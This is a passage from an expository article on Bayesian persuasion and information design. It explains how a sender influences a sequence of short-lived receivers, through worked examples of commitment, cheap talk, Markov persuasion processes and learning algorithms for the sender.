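# How a patient sender persuades a sequence of short-lived receivers, and what limits its influence

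## What can an informed sender gain from a receiver who decides only once?

In game theory, persuasion means influencing someone's decision by controlling what they learn. The sender knows something that bears on a choice the receiver has to make. For example, a shop describes its goods to a customer, a brokerage recommends a share to a client, or a ride-hailing company tells freelance drivers where to find passengers. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica 2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes persuasion from two other ways of changing what people do, altering their incentives and making an action easier to carry out. A sender who persuades only supplies information, and the receiver interprets it knowing that the sender has interests of its own.

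In the dynamic version of the problem, one sender faces a sequence of receivers. Each receiver makes one decision, choosing the action she expects to benefit her most at that moment, and then leaves. *Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), written with online platforms in mind, calls these receivers myopic, meaning they care only about the present period.

The state is the fact that the sender observes and the receiver would like to know. A signalling rule gives the probability that the sender sends each message in each state. "Always tell the truth" is a signalling rule, and so is "toss a coin and lie if it lands heads". The receiver's belief about the state before the message is her prior, and her belief after it is her posterior.

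Two strands of theory start from this set-up and differ on whether the sender can commit in advance to how it will communicate. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who learns the state and then says whatever suits it. This is cheap talk, meaning that messages have no direct effect on payoffs, cannot be verified and bind nobody. Their sender privately knows a number and, in equilibrium, reports only which of several ranges it falls in. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.) The closer the two parties' interests, the more the sender can credibly convey. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the sender more power by letting it commit to a signalling rule before it learns the state. The receiver knows the rule, and the sender cannot depart from it afterwards. Economists call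 choosing a rule under this commitment Bayesian persuasion, because the receiver revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

### Why the receivers' short lives matter

Two parties who expect to meet again can trade favours over time. A regular customer might buy a doubtful item today to stay on good terms with an honest shop, or boycott a shop that lied to her last month even though today's offer looks worth the money. A customer who will never return has no reason to do either. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) formalised this observation in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*. Short-run players do not care about the future, so in every equilibrium they must always play a best response to their current situation.

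A short-lived receiver cannot reward or punish the sender for the sake of later periods, and the sender cannot threaten her with later consequences, so the sender can influence her only through her beliefs. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, contrast this with repeated games in which everybody is long-lived. In those games, truthful equilibria are enough to determine which payoffs are attainable, and senders don't need to manipulate anyone's beliefs. Later short-lived receivers may stop believing a sender with a bad record, but each does so only when disbelief is the sensible response to the message she has just received.

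The sender, for its part, adds up its payoffs over time. Its discount factor, written δ and lying between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one. If it earns u₀ today, u₁ in the next period and so on, it values the whole stream at

u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

Multiplying this sum by (1 − δ) turns it into an average per period, so an endless stream of sales can be compared with a single one. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) uses this convention. A patient sender has a δ close to 1. The first ten periods carry about 65% of the total weight when δ is 0.9 and only about 10% when δ is 0.99, so a patient sender will readily give up a few early sales for a lasting improvement in later ones. A myopic receiver has a discount factor of zero.

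### A seller and its buyers

Best and Quigley use the example of an online seller who offers one item each period at a fixed price of 2. A good item is worth 3 to the buyer and a bad one is worth 1, so she gains 1 from buying a good item, loses 1 from buying a bad one, and gets 0 if she declines. The seller earns 1 from selling either kind. Each item is good with prior probability μ = 1/3, independently of quality in other periods. Everybody knows all of this, but only the seller sees whether the current item is good.

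A buyer who believes the item is good with probability p expects a payoff of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from buying, so she buys when p is at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent and, by the usual convention, which Kamenica and Gentzkow also adopt, does what the sender prefers. With only the prior to go on, she expects to lose 1/3 from buying, so she does not buy.

Suppose first that the seller's messages are cheap talk and that it meets only this one buyer. If she bought whenever she heard "good", the seller would say "good" about everything. The message would then carry no information, so her belief would stay at 1/3 and she would decline. Using other messages doesn't help the seller. They cannot all raise the buyer's belief, so at least one leaves it at 1/3 or below, and she declines after that message. The seller would send that message only if every other message also earned it nothing,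 so sales are zero in every equilibrium. In the simplest equilibrium, called babbling, messages carry no information and the buyer ignores them.

Now suppose the seller commits to telling the truth. When it says an item is good, the buyer believes it and buys. One item in three is good, so the seller makes 1/3 of a sale per period on average. The buyer gains 1 from each good item, so her average surplus is also 1/3.

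The seller can do better than this by committing to lie, within limits. Let it call every good item good and also call half of the bad ones good. Out of 300 items, 100 are good and 200 are bad; the seller describes 200 as good, and 100 of those really are. A buyer who knows the rule and hears "good" applies Bayes' rule:

Pr(item is good, given "good") = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2

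That is just enough for her to buy. The seller now sells in two periods out of three, twice as often as an honest seller would. The buyer gains 1 on half of her purchases and loses 1 on the other half, so her net gain is zero.

| | Buyer's belief after "good" | Sales per period | Buyer's surplus per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot cheap talk (babbling) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Commitment to the truth | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
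| Best committed rule (half the bad items called good) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |

If the seller calls a fraction x of its bad items good, the buyer's belief that an item is good after hearing "good" is 1/(1 + 2x). When x is at most 1/2, she buys after "good", sales are (1 + 2x)/3 and her surplus is (1 − 2x)/3. These add up to 2/3, so more lying within this range moves value from the buyer to the seller without reducing the total. When x is above 1/2, the seller sells nothing because the buyer's belief after "good" is too low for her to buy. At a lying rate of 60%, for example, it is only about 45%.

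For any prior μ below one half, Pei gives the best lying rate as μ/(1 − μ) and the resulting payoff as 2μ, at least when lying does not itself reduce the sender's payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has the same structure. A prosecutor wants a conviction, a judge wants to convict only the guilty, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

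### Posteriors must average to the prior

It can look as though the seller has tricked a rational buyer into optimism. It has not, and Bayes' rule is the reason. Weight each possible posterior by the probability of the message that produces it, and the average always comes back to the prior. Under the best committed rule the buyer's belief is 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3:

2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3

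Under truth-telling the same sum is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0, again 1/3. A sender can change how spread out the receiver's posteriors are, but their average always equals the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signalling rule produces it. The probability of sending a message in a given state is the posterior probability of that state after the message, multiplied by the overall probability of the message and divided by the prior probability of the state. For the message "good" and a bad item this gives (1/2 × 2/3) / (2/3) = 1/2, the lying rate found above.

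The seller profits because the buyer either purchases or refuses, and raising her belief from 1/3 to 1/2 makes her purchase. To raise her belief in some periods, the seller must lower it in others, here to 0, but this loses no sales because the buyer already refuses at 1/3. If buyers instead purchased a quantity proportional to their belief, no signalling rule would sell more on average than staying silent, because no rule changes the average belief.

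The seller's best attainable payoff can be found by plotting the seller's payoff v(p) against the buyer's belief p. The payoff is 0 when p is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A rule with two messages corresponds to two points on this graph, and its value is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining them. Truth-telling joins the points at beliefs 0 and 1, and that line has height 1/3 at the prior μ = 1/3. Joining the points at beliefs 0 and 1/2 gives a steeper line with height 2/3 at the same prior, which is the most any pair of points can achieve.

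Repeat the exercise for every prior and the highest reachable points trace out the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never dips below the original graph:

V(μ) = 2μ for μ up to 1/2, and V(μ) = 1 above that

The sender's best payoff under commitment is the height of this envelope at the prior, and it gains from persuasion exactly where the envelope lies above the graph. In the example, this happens at every prior strictly between 0 and 1/2. At priors of 1/2 or higher, the buyer purchases without further information, which could only make her less likely to buy. Kamenica and Gentzkow credit Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who had used very similar methods to analyse repeated games in which one player knows more than the other.

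### When is a recommendation worth following?

The picture works well with two or three states but not with twenty. Computer scientists who study persuasion therefore usually write the problem as a set of inequalities. They can treat every message as a recommendation to take some action, without loss of generality. If a buyer would purchase after hearing either "excellent" or "decent", she would also purchase if she knew only that the seller had sent one of the two, so the seller can replace both with "buy".

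A recommendation is persuasive if the receiver does at least as well by following it as by doing anything else. Write μ(ω) for the prior probability of state ω, π(a|ω) for the probability that the sender recommends action a in that state, and u(ω, a) for the receiver's payoff. Wu and colleagues state the constraint as follows:

Σ over ω of μ(ω) π(a|ω) [u(ω, a) − u(ω, a′)] ≥ 0, for every recommended action a and every alternative a′

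The bracket is what the receiver gains in state ω by obeying rather than switching to a′. The factors in front weight it by how often that state occurs together with the recommendation. For the buyer, let the seller recommend buying with probability y when the item is good and x when it is bad. Obeying "buy" instead of declining is worth +1 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, so the constraint reads

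(1/3)y − (2/3)x ≥ 0, or x ≤ y/2

The seller wants to maximise its sales, (1/3)y + (2/3)x. It sets y = 1, so the constraint limits x to 1/2, and sales are 2/3. The corresponding constraint for "don't buy" holds as a strict inequality, because every item the seller advises against is bad.

Because the objective and constraints are all linear in the probabilities, a computer can solve much larger versions of the problem as linear programs. The solution also has two features that Kamenica and Gentzkow find in much broader classes of problems. First, when the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain it is the right one. Second, if she would not have taken the sender's favorite action without its information, then whenever she does take it, she is indifferent between taking it and refusing, because a committed sender gives her only as much reliable information as it takes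 to persuade her.

### What commitment adds to talk

The best committed rule works only if a seller with a bad item admits it when the coin comes up "admit it", even though this loses a sale. Commitment forces the seller to do so. Under cheap talk, the seller would say "good" instead. The buyer foresees this, so the seller sells nothing, despite having the same information.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, work out how much a sender loses without commitment when, like the seller, it wants the same thing in every state. All the messages it uses in equilibrium must earn it the same payoff, because otherwise it would send only the more profitable ones. On the graph, it can therefore join two points only with a flat line. Its best payoff from cheap talk is the height of a lower curve, the quasiconcave envelope, and the gap between this curve and the concave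 envelope is the value of commitment. For the online seller, flat lines don't raise the step, so the gap is the full 2μ, or 2/3 at the example's prior.

Cheap talk is sometimes more useful than this. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be. The think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first and 0 if he passes neither. He will pass a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is good. In the best equilibrium, the think tank recommends the second reform whenever it is good and a third of the time when it is not, which leaves the lawmaker exactly 75% sure. He then passes it only half the time. This makes either recommendation worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to favour one over the other. If the think tank could commit to the same signalling rule,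 the lawmaker could follow its advice every time, and its average payoff would rise from 1 to 5/3.

Commitment has no value in some problems. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) shows that, with finitely many states and actions and outside a negligible set of coincidental preferences, commitment helps the sender if and only if its best committed rule involves randomising. Suppose a best rule has no randomness, but in some state the sender would rather send a different message from the prescribed one. The sender could then have done better with a rule that sends the different message in that state with a small probability, too small to change how receivers respond. This contradicts the original rule being the best, so the sender must be willing to follow that rule even without commitment. Commitment does help the online seller, because its best rule needs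 a coin toss for every bad item.

Such cases are not rare. Kamenica and Lin calculate that when the receiver has two actions and there are many possible states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all combinations of preferences. Commitment can still help a sender that cannot randomize. A seller that could commit only to rules without randomness would choose to tell the truth and make an average of 1/3 of a sale per period, rather than none.

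Whether a sender has this power depends on the institution. A prosecutor in the United States must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's ruling in Brady v. Maryland, and will willingly disclose the rest. Medical researchers who want to publish a randomised trial in a major journal must register it before they enrol any patients. A school can publish its grading policy and apply it to many students, so that employers know what share of them gets each grade. In all of these cases, something outside the sender's control makes the rule credible. The online seller lacks such support, because buyers see the item's description but never see the coin.

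The committed case is still a useful benchmark for a sender who cannot commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication, including cheap talk, can give the sender a higher payoff than its best committed rule. This maximum is the commitment payoff, known in the reputation literature as the Stackelberg payoff. For the online seller, it is 2/3 of a sale per period. If the seller cannot commit and will never meet the buyer again, it gets zero.

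## How does a sender bound to a rule plan over many receivers?

Best and Quigley's online seller doesn't need to plan, because each item's quality is independent of the last one's and a buyer's decision changes nothing for the next buyer. A committed seller can therefore repeat its best one-period rule and average 2/3 of a sale per period. Planning matters when today's message affects later periods. This happens if the state persists, because what receivers learn about it today is still informative tomorrow. It also happens if receivers' actions change the circumstances in which later receivers decide.

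### A beep that comes late

*Beeps* (Ely 2017) studies a state that changes by itself while the sender watches. In the example that gives the paper its title, emails arrive at random, λ per hour on average, and a worker cannot see them while she works. She stops to check when she believes the probability that an email is waiting is above p*. The sender sees the inbox and wants her to work for as long as possible. It controls the computer's beep and commits to a rule, known to the worker, that links beeps to arrivals.

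The worker is a single person, but at every moment she does what is best given her current belief and ignores the future. A sequence of short-lived workers would behave the same way if each knew which beeps had sounded before.

Suppose one email arrives per hour on average and the threshold is 1/2. If the computer never beeps, the worker can judge only by how much time has passed. The probability that at least one email has arrived after t hours is 1 − e^(−t), which reaches 1/2 when t = ln 2, so she works for about 0.69 hours and then checks.

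If the computer beeps as soon as an email arrives, silence means the inbox is empty. The worker stays until the first beep, which comes after one hour on average. This helps the sender because the worker no longer leaves when she only suspects that an email has arrived, but she still leaves as soon as one does.

Now suppose the computer beeps 0.69 hours after the first email arrives. No beep is possible in the first 0.69 hours, so the worker learns nothing and her belief that an email has arrived climbs to 1/2. After that, if she has heard nothing by time t, she knows that no email arrived before t − 0.69. The probability that one has arrived since is 1 − e^(−0.69) = 1/2. This probability doesn't depend on t, so her belief stays at 1/2 and she keeps working until she hears the beep. She works for 1 + 0.69 = 1.69 hours on average.

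The length of the delay matters. With a delay of one hour, her belief would pass 1/2 before any beep could sound, and she would leave after 0.69 hours, just as she would if the computer had no beep.

The sender could also let chance decide which emails trigger a beep. Ely gives the formula for this case in the article's online appendix. If each email sets off an immediate beep with probability z, the expected working time is

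[1 − (1 − p*)^(z/(1−z))] / (λz)

With the numbers above, the best z is close to 0.8. The worker's belief then takes about 3.5 hours to rise to 1/2, but she usually hears a beep and checks her inbox well before that.

| The sender's rule | Worker's belief while she hears nothing | Expected working time |
|---|---|---|
| Never beep | Rises to 1/2 after 0.69 hours | 0.69 hours |
| Beep at once for every email | Stays at 0 | 1 hour |
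| Beep at once for four emails in five | Rises to 1/2 after about 3.5 hours | 1.17 hours |
| Beep 0.69 hours after the first email | Rises to 1/2 after 0.69 hours and stays there | 1.69 hours |

No rule can do better than the delayed beep, again because posteriors must average to the prior. At time t, the worker's possible beliefs must average to 1 − e^(−t) under any rule. Once this exceeds 1/2, no rule can guarantee that she is at her desk. The sender's best option is to put as much probability as it can, say w, on the belief 1/2, and the rest on the belief 1. Averaging gives w/2 + (1 − w) = 1 − e^(−t), so w = 2e^(−t). Under the delayed beep, the worker is still at her desk at time t if no email arrived before t − ln 2, which has probability e^(−(t − ln 2)), also equal to 2e^(−t). The delayed beep gives the highest possible chance of work at every moment, so it is the best rule however patient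 the sender is.

The sender needs commitment because it would rather not beep once an email has arrived. A worker who suspected this would learn nothing from silence and would leave after 0.69 hours.

Ely also lets the state switch back, as if waiting emails could disappear. If the long-run probability of a waiting email is at or below the threshold, the sender only has to bring the worker's belief down to the threshold, and she will then work forever without further messages. If the long-run probability is higher, the sender can still bring her back to work after she has heard the beep. It gives an all-clear whenever the inbox empties and sometimes when it has not. The false all-clears are just frequent enough that hearing an all-clear leaves her belief at 1/2, so she returns to work.

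### When can the sender ignore the future?

With the delayed beep, the sender never gives up work now to get more work later. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, examine how generally this holds. Their sender is an adviser who earns a fee whenever an investor invests, and the investor invests whenever his expected profit is not negative. As they point out, this covers short-lived investors. Market conditions follow a Markov chain, so the next period's conditions depend only on the present ones and on chance. Releasing information may earn the adviser a fee today, but if conditions persist, it also reduces the adviser's informational advantage later.

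The concave envelope that solves the one-period problem solves this one too, applied to a different graph. Let v(p) be the sender's payoff today when the receiver's belief after the message is p, and let f(p) be the belief this turns into by tomorrow if nobody says anything more. The value of the whole future, V, satisfies

V(p) = cav[(1 − δ)v + δ(V ∘ f)](p)

Here cav is the concave envelope, and V ∘ f is the value of tomorrow's starting belief. The sender adds today's payoff at each belief to the discounted value of the starting belief it leads to tomorrow, then takes the concave envelope of the sum.

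Because V is concave, spreading out the receiver's beliefs cannot raise the sender's expected payoff from tomorrow onwards. The sender could wait and reveal the same information tomorrow. It should therefore disclose information only for an immediate gain, and say nothing to a receiver who is already willing to do what it wants.

Renault and colleagues define the greedy policy as the one that, in each period, makes investment as likely as possible while revealing no more than that requires. They prove that with two states and two actions, this policy is optimal from any starting belief. It doesn't depend on the discount factor or on how quickly conditions change, so a patient sender will send the same messages as one who cares only about today.

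This is no longer true with three states. Renault and colleagues give a counterexample, presented here with numbers filled in. Investing earns 1 when conditions are good, loses about 0.01 when they are flat and loses 1 when they are bad. At the start, conditions are bad with probability 98% and good with probability 2%. In each period, good or bad conditions stay the same with probability 1/2 and otherwise turn flat permanently.

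A greedy adviser uses all its good news immediately. It recommends investing whenever conditions are good and in an equal number of cases when they are bad, or 4% of cases in total. In the other 96%, the investor learns that conditions are bad and knows they can never become good, so he never invests. Averaged over time, the adviser's payoff is at most 0.04.

An adviser who stays silent in the first period faces better odds in the second, when conditions are flat with probability 50%, bad with probability 49% and good with probability 1%. Flat conditions are almost harmless, so a very small chance of good ones makes up for them. The adviser can therefore recommend investing whenever conditions are flat and in about half of the good cases, and the investor will follow the advice. This recommendation is made with probability of about 50.5%. If the discount factor is 1/2, this one period adds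 about 0.126 to the adviser's average payoff, more than three times what the adviser could earn over the whole future by being greedy.

Renault and colleagues regard such cases as fairly extreme. They study processes in which conditions stay the same until a random shock and are then redrawn from a fixed distribution. For these processes, the greedy policy is optimal with any number of states if the investor's initial belief equals the long-run probabilities. From other initial beliefs, the adviser has an optimal policy that becomes greedy after some finite time. These problems are usually called *Markovian persuasion*, and *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) continues the study of how the sender's value behaves.

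The sender also has a reason to plan when receivers have more actions to choose from, even with only two states. In *Markovian Persuasion with Two States*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues (2022) study a seller of wine whose quality varies with the weather. Buyers order more cases when they are more confident in the quality. The seller always wants them to order more, though each additional case is worth less to it. Without new information from the seller, the buyers' belief moves towards the long-run probability of good quality.

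When the belief is below the long-run level, the seller should act greedily. It keeps splitting the belief between the two nearest thresholds, the point at which buyers order their present number of cases and the point at which they would order more. When the belief is above the long-run level, the best policy alternates. Just above a threshold, the seller stays silent and lets the belief slide. Just below the next one, it splits the belief between that threshold and a lower point. (The paper's introduction describes the wine example the other way round, but its theorem gives the cases in this order.)

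The difference comes from how fast the belief falls. Suppose the long-run belief is 0.5, the gap between the buyers' belief and 0.5 closes at a rate of 1 per month, and buyers now believe 0.9. If the seller stays silent, the belief takes 0.69 months to fall to 0.7. If the seller instead keeps splitting the belief between 0.9 and 0.7 until it lands on 0.7, this takes only 0.5 months on average, because the belief drifts fastest when it is furthest from its long-run level. A seller whose buyers are too optimistic wants a slow decline, which favours silence. But splitting keeps some buyers at the higher threshold, where they order more, and near that threshold this benefit outweighs the faster decline.

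Planning ahead can also change how much a sender reveals. In Ely's appendix, a monopolist's revenue rises with buyers' confidence, first at a falling rate and then at a rising rate. A monopolist that considered only one period would sometimes lower confident buyers' belief to about 0.031, while one that planned ahead would lower it only to about 0.058.

### When one receiver's choice changes the next one's situation

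In all of these models, the receivers' actions do not affect the state. Reading an email, for example, does not make another one arrive. But when a driver follows a ride-hailing platform's suggestion to move to another district, the supply of cars changes in both districts, so the next driver faces a slightly different state. Wu and colleagues introduced the Markov persuasion process to describe such cases.

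The model has two kinds of facts. The state, written ω, is again what only the sender observes, such as which riders are active at the moment. The situation, written s, is public, such as how many drivers are in each district. (Wu and colleagues themselves call the first the outcome and the second the state.) There are H periods, and each period h goes as follows:

1. A new receiver arrives, who knows the situation, her prior over the states and her own payoffs.
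2. The sender commits to a signalling rule for that situation.
3. The sender observes the state and recommends an action.
4. The receiver acts, both parties collect their payoffs and she leaves for good.
5. Chance determines the next situation, with probabilities that depend on the present situation, the state and the action she took.

The sender can work out its best plan by starting at the end. In the last period it faces an ordinary one-shot persuasion problem in each possible situation. Once it knows what each of these is worth, it can solve the period before, and so on back to the first. Write v(s, ω, a) for the sender's payoff and P(s′|s, ω, a) for the probability that situation s′ comes next. The sender's value in situation s at period h is

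V_h(s) = max over persuasive π of Σ_ω Σ_a μ(ω|s) π(a|s, ω) [v(s, ω, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s, ω, a) V_{h+1}(s′)]

with V_{H+1} = 0. The payoffs, priors and probabilities may also vary from one period to the next. This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning over time, with one restriction added. The sender may choose only rules π that meet the persuasiveness constraint of the one-shot problem, applied to the prior and the receiver's payoffs in each situation.

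An ordinary planner would pick the action with the largest bracketed term, but a sender has to persuade a receiver to take it. A short-lived receiver does not care where her action leads, so the future enters the sender's objective but not the constraint. The constraint therefore leaves out how the new situation affects later receivers.

A two-period example shows the value of planning. Receiver 1 is the buyer from the running example, with a prior of 1/3 and a threshold of 1/2, but here her acceptance costs the sender 0.1, perhaps because the sender has to offer a discount. Receiver 2's prior is 0.6 if receiver 1 accepts and 1/3 if she refuses. Receiver 2's acceptance pays the sender 1. The sender weights both periods equally.

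If receiver 2's prior is 0.6, she accepts without any information, and the sender earns 1. If it is 1/3, the sender earns 2/3, as in the running example.

Going back to period 1, an acceptance is worth −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 to the sender and a refusal is worth 0.67. The sender wants receiver 1 to accept, even though it loses money on her. With the best rule from the running example, she accepts with probability 2/3. The total is

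2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.82

A sender that looked only one step ahead would see a loss of 0.1 and no benefit, so it would tell receiver 1 nothing. She would refuse, and the sender would then earn 0.67 from receiver 2.

| What the sender does in period 1 | Chance that receiver 1 accepts | Sender's total over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing (looks one step ahead) | 0 | 0.67 |
| Tells the truth | 1/3 | 0.74 |
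| Calls half of the bad items good (plans ahead) | 2/3 | 0.82 |
| Chooses the receiver's action itself, for comparison | 1 | 0.90 |

The sender uses the same signalling rule on receiver 1 as a seller who profits from her would. Planning ahead changes only which action the sender wants from her. With a discount factor δ on the second period, the sender gains δ × 1/3 and loses 0.1 when she accepts, so steering her is worthwhile when δ is above 0.3, which doesn't require an especially patient sender.

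A sender may also want to prevent an action that would spoil the next situation, and its information limits it here too. If receiver 1's prior were 0.6, she would accept without further information. The sender could advise her to refuse all the bad items and two thirds of the good ones, so that her belief on hearing this advice would be exactly 1/2. She would then refuse 80% of the time, which is the most the sender could achieve.

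### Short-lived receivers are easy to plan against

The two-period case took a few lines of arithmetic, but real platforms have many situations, states and actions. Wu and colleagues find that computing the best plan is still manageable in the finite version of their model, because the maximisation at each step is a linear program.

Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, reach the same conclusion for a process that never ends. In each situation, their sender considers all the combinations of states and actions that persuasive advice can bring about. It then plans in the usual way, treating each combination as one of its own actions. There are infinitely many combinations, but linear inequalities describe the whole set, and a standard method can search it without listing its members. The running time is polynomial, which means it grows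 no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Gan and colleagues then consider a receiver who stays and cares about her own future. What she does in one situation now depends on the information she expects in all the others, so the sender can't solve the situations separately. They show that even getting close to the best signalling rule is NP-hard, which means that a fast (polynomial-time) method for doing so would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If they are right, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the sender more than a fraction of its best payoff, even when there are only two states, and that fraction shrinks almost in proportion to the number of situations in which the state is uncertain. Gan and colleagues describe the change from a receiver with a discount factor of zero to one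 with a positive discount factor as a "phase transition".

A small example from the paper shows the difficulty. The sender wants the receiver to move from a first situation to a second and then to a third. In the first situation, the receiver can do well only if she knows the state, and without information she takes an action that leaves the sender with nothing. If she is myopic, the sender can tell her the state there. She then moves to the second situation, takes the action that looks best to her, and ends up in the third, and the sender earns 6.

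A far-sighted receiver treated the same way would keep going back to the first situation, where the information is so useful, and the sender would earn only 4/3. The sender has to make its advice worse to get her to move on. For instance, it could tell her the better action 10% of the time and recommend one at random otherwise. Or it could give her full information as long as she follows its advice and threaten to give her none once she disobeys.

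The threat works more generally. Gan and colleagues define a receiver who plans ahead but assumes the sender will never tell her anything again, and compute the best rule against her in polynomial time. If the sender adds the threat of silence to this rule, a fully far-sighted receiver will also follow the advice, though the sender's payoff may fall short of the best possible.

The hardness result applies to signalling rules without memory, a limit that *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (2023) stresses. Gan and colleagues extend the result to rules that remember any fixed number of periods, but it does not cover rules that depend on the whole history, which later work has studied. *Information Bargaining* (2025) reports that memoryless rules are not optimal against far-sighted receivers and that Bernasconi and colleagues have proposed a convenient class of history-dependent rules,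 which they call promise-form. It also compares the threat of silence to a grim trigger, the strategy in repeated games of ending cooperation for good after a single breach.

Gan and colleagues note that when a sender faces short-lived receivers, its best memoryless rule remains optimal even when rules with memory are allowed. These receivers do not respond to promises or threats, so the sender only needs to consider the current situation.

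Gan and colleagues tested their rules on randomly generated problems, typically with ten situations, ten states and ten actions. They compared the planned rule with saying nothing and with choosing the receivers' actions directly. When the two sides' payoffs were unrelated or partly aligned, the planned rule earned the sender almost as much as direct control. Its advantage over silence appeared to shrink as their interests became more opposed. Random payoffs are an easy test because they contain few sharp conflicts, and the simulated receivers were calculating agents rather than people. Still, the result suggests that a sender with good information may gain little from also being able to give orders.

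### Can the sender learn the plan as it goes?

So far the sender has known everything about the process except the states still to come. A new platform may not know how often each state occurs, how actions change the situation or even what each action will be worth to it. Wu and colleagues let such a sender learn by playing the same H-period process T times, with H new receivers in each run, or episode. They measure its performance by its regret, which is the total it would have earned by using the best plan from the start minus what it does earn. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

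This is harder in persuasion than in ordinary learning by trial and error, because the best rules leave the receiver exactly indifferent. If the online seller doesn't know the prior of 1/3 and estimates it from past items as 0.34, the best lying rate will appear to be 0.34/0.66, or about 51.5%. At that rate, a buyer who knows the true prior will have a belief of about 0.49 when she hears "good", and will decline, so the seller loses all its sales because its estimate was off by less than one percentage point.

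OP4, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, deals with this problem by keeping a range of priors consistent with the data and using only rules that would be persuasive under all of them. Such a rule always exists, because telling the whole truth is persuasive under any prior. If the range runs from 0.31 to 0.36, the seller behaves as if the prior were 0.31, the lowest value. It then calls 45% of its bad items good and sells 0.63 items per period instead of 0.67.

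By contrast, OP4 is optimistic about the value of actions. In the two-period example, a sender that didn't know what an acceptance leads to would see only a loss of 0.1 from persuading receiver 1. It might never persuade her and so never discover the better situation. OP4 therefore adds a bonus to the estimated value of any combination of situation, state and action that has rarely occurred. The bonus shrinks as experience accumulates.

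With high probability, the regret of OP4 grows no faster than the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors. The seller's case helps explain the square root. After t episodes, the margin of error on the prior is proportional to 1/√t, and the seller loses a similar amount by being cautious. Over T episodes, these losses add up in proportion to 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T, which is roughly 2√T. At this rate, a hundred times as many episodes means ten times the total regret and a tenth of the average loss per episode.

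The guarantee assumes that the sender knows the receivers' payoffs, which Wu and colleagues justify by noting that a platform often sets the pay rates itself. It also assumes that the receivers know the prior, which the sender is still trying to estimate. Finally, every action must be the receiver's best one by a margin of at least D in some minimum share of cases. The online buyer example meets this condition, since buying is better by 1 for a third of the items and declining is better by 1 for the rest. If an action were optimal only under one exact belief, a sender without exact knowledge of the prior could never reliably get receivers to take it, and the sender's regret could grow in proportion to T.

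Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Persuasion Processes: Learning to Persuade from Scratch*, object to the first condition because a film-streaming service, for example, does not know its viewers' tastes. They object to the last because the bound on regret is proportional to 1/D, which can become very large if some action is best for the receiver only under a small set of rules. In their version, neither the sender nor the receivers know anything about the environment at the start.

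Such a sender cannot give persuasive advice in every episode, because it has to use some episodes to find out what the receivers want. In these episodes it will sometimes recommend actions that are not in their interest. Bacchiocchi and colleagues therefore measure both the sender's regret and the violation, which is the total amount by which the sender's recommendations fall short of what would have been best for the receivers.

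If the sender learns after each episode what every available action would have paid in the cases it met, total regret and total violation both grow like √T, where T is the number of episodes. If it sees only the payoffs of the actions that receivers took, it has to trade one off against the other. For any α from 1/2 to 1, an algorithm can achieve regret of order T^α and violation of order T^(1−α/2), and provably no algorithm can improve on this trade-off. A higher α means more exploration, which increases the sender's regret but reduces the violation borne by receivers. Over a million episodes, ignoring constant factors, α = 1/2 gives a regret of 1,000 and a violation of about 32,000, while α = 2/3 gives 10,000 for both.

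Bacchiocchi and colleagues assume that receivers follow the recommendations throughout, on the grounds that the average violation per episode goes to zero. This justification is weaker for short-lived receivers than for a single long-lived one, because someone who arrives in the tenth episode makes one decision and leaves long before the advice becomes reliable. She may still follow it, since she has no better information.

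Two 2026 papers extend the learning problem. In *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion*, the sender faces a series of Markov persuasion processes, again knowing nothing in advance, and can apply what it learned in earlier ones to the next. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* returns to repeated rounds in which the situation doesn't change, but gives each receiver some private information. The sender knows the prior and everybody's payoffs, but not how the receiver's private information depends on the state, so it can't tell in advance which messages will convince her.

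*Learning to Design Information* (2026) instead models a learning sender facing a receiver who stays for all T periods and knows the sender's algorithm. The receiver can choose her actions to influence what the algorithm learns. For example, she may gain by turning down an offer she likes today if this leads the sender to be more informative later. A short-lived receiver never has a reason to do this, so the sender can treat her actions as reliable evidence of what persuades her.

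## What can a patient sender gain when nothing binds it to a rule?

If the online seller cannot commit to a rule and faces only one buyer, it sells nothing. Its prospects improve if it offers a new item every period and each buyer can look up what it said about earlier items and how they turned out. A lie that wins a sale today may then cost it several later sales.

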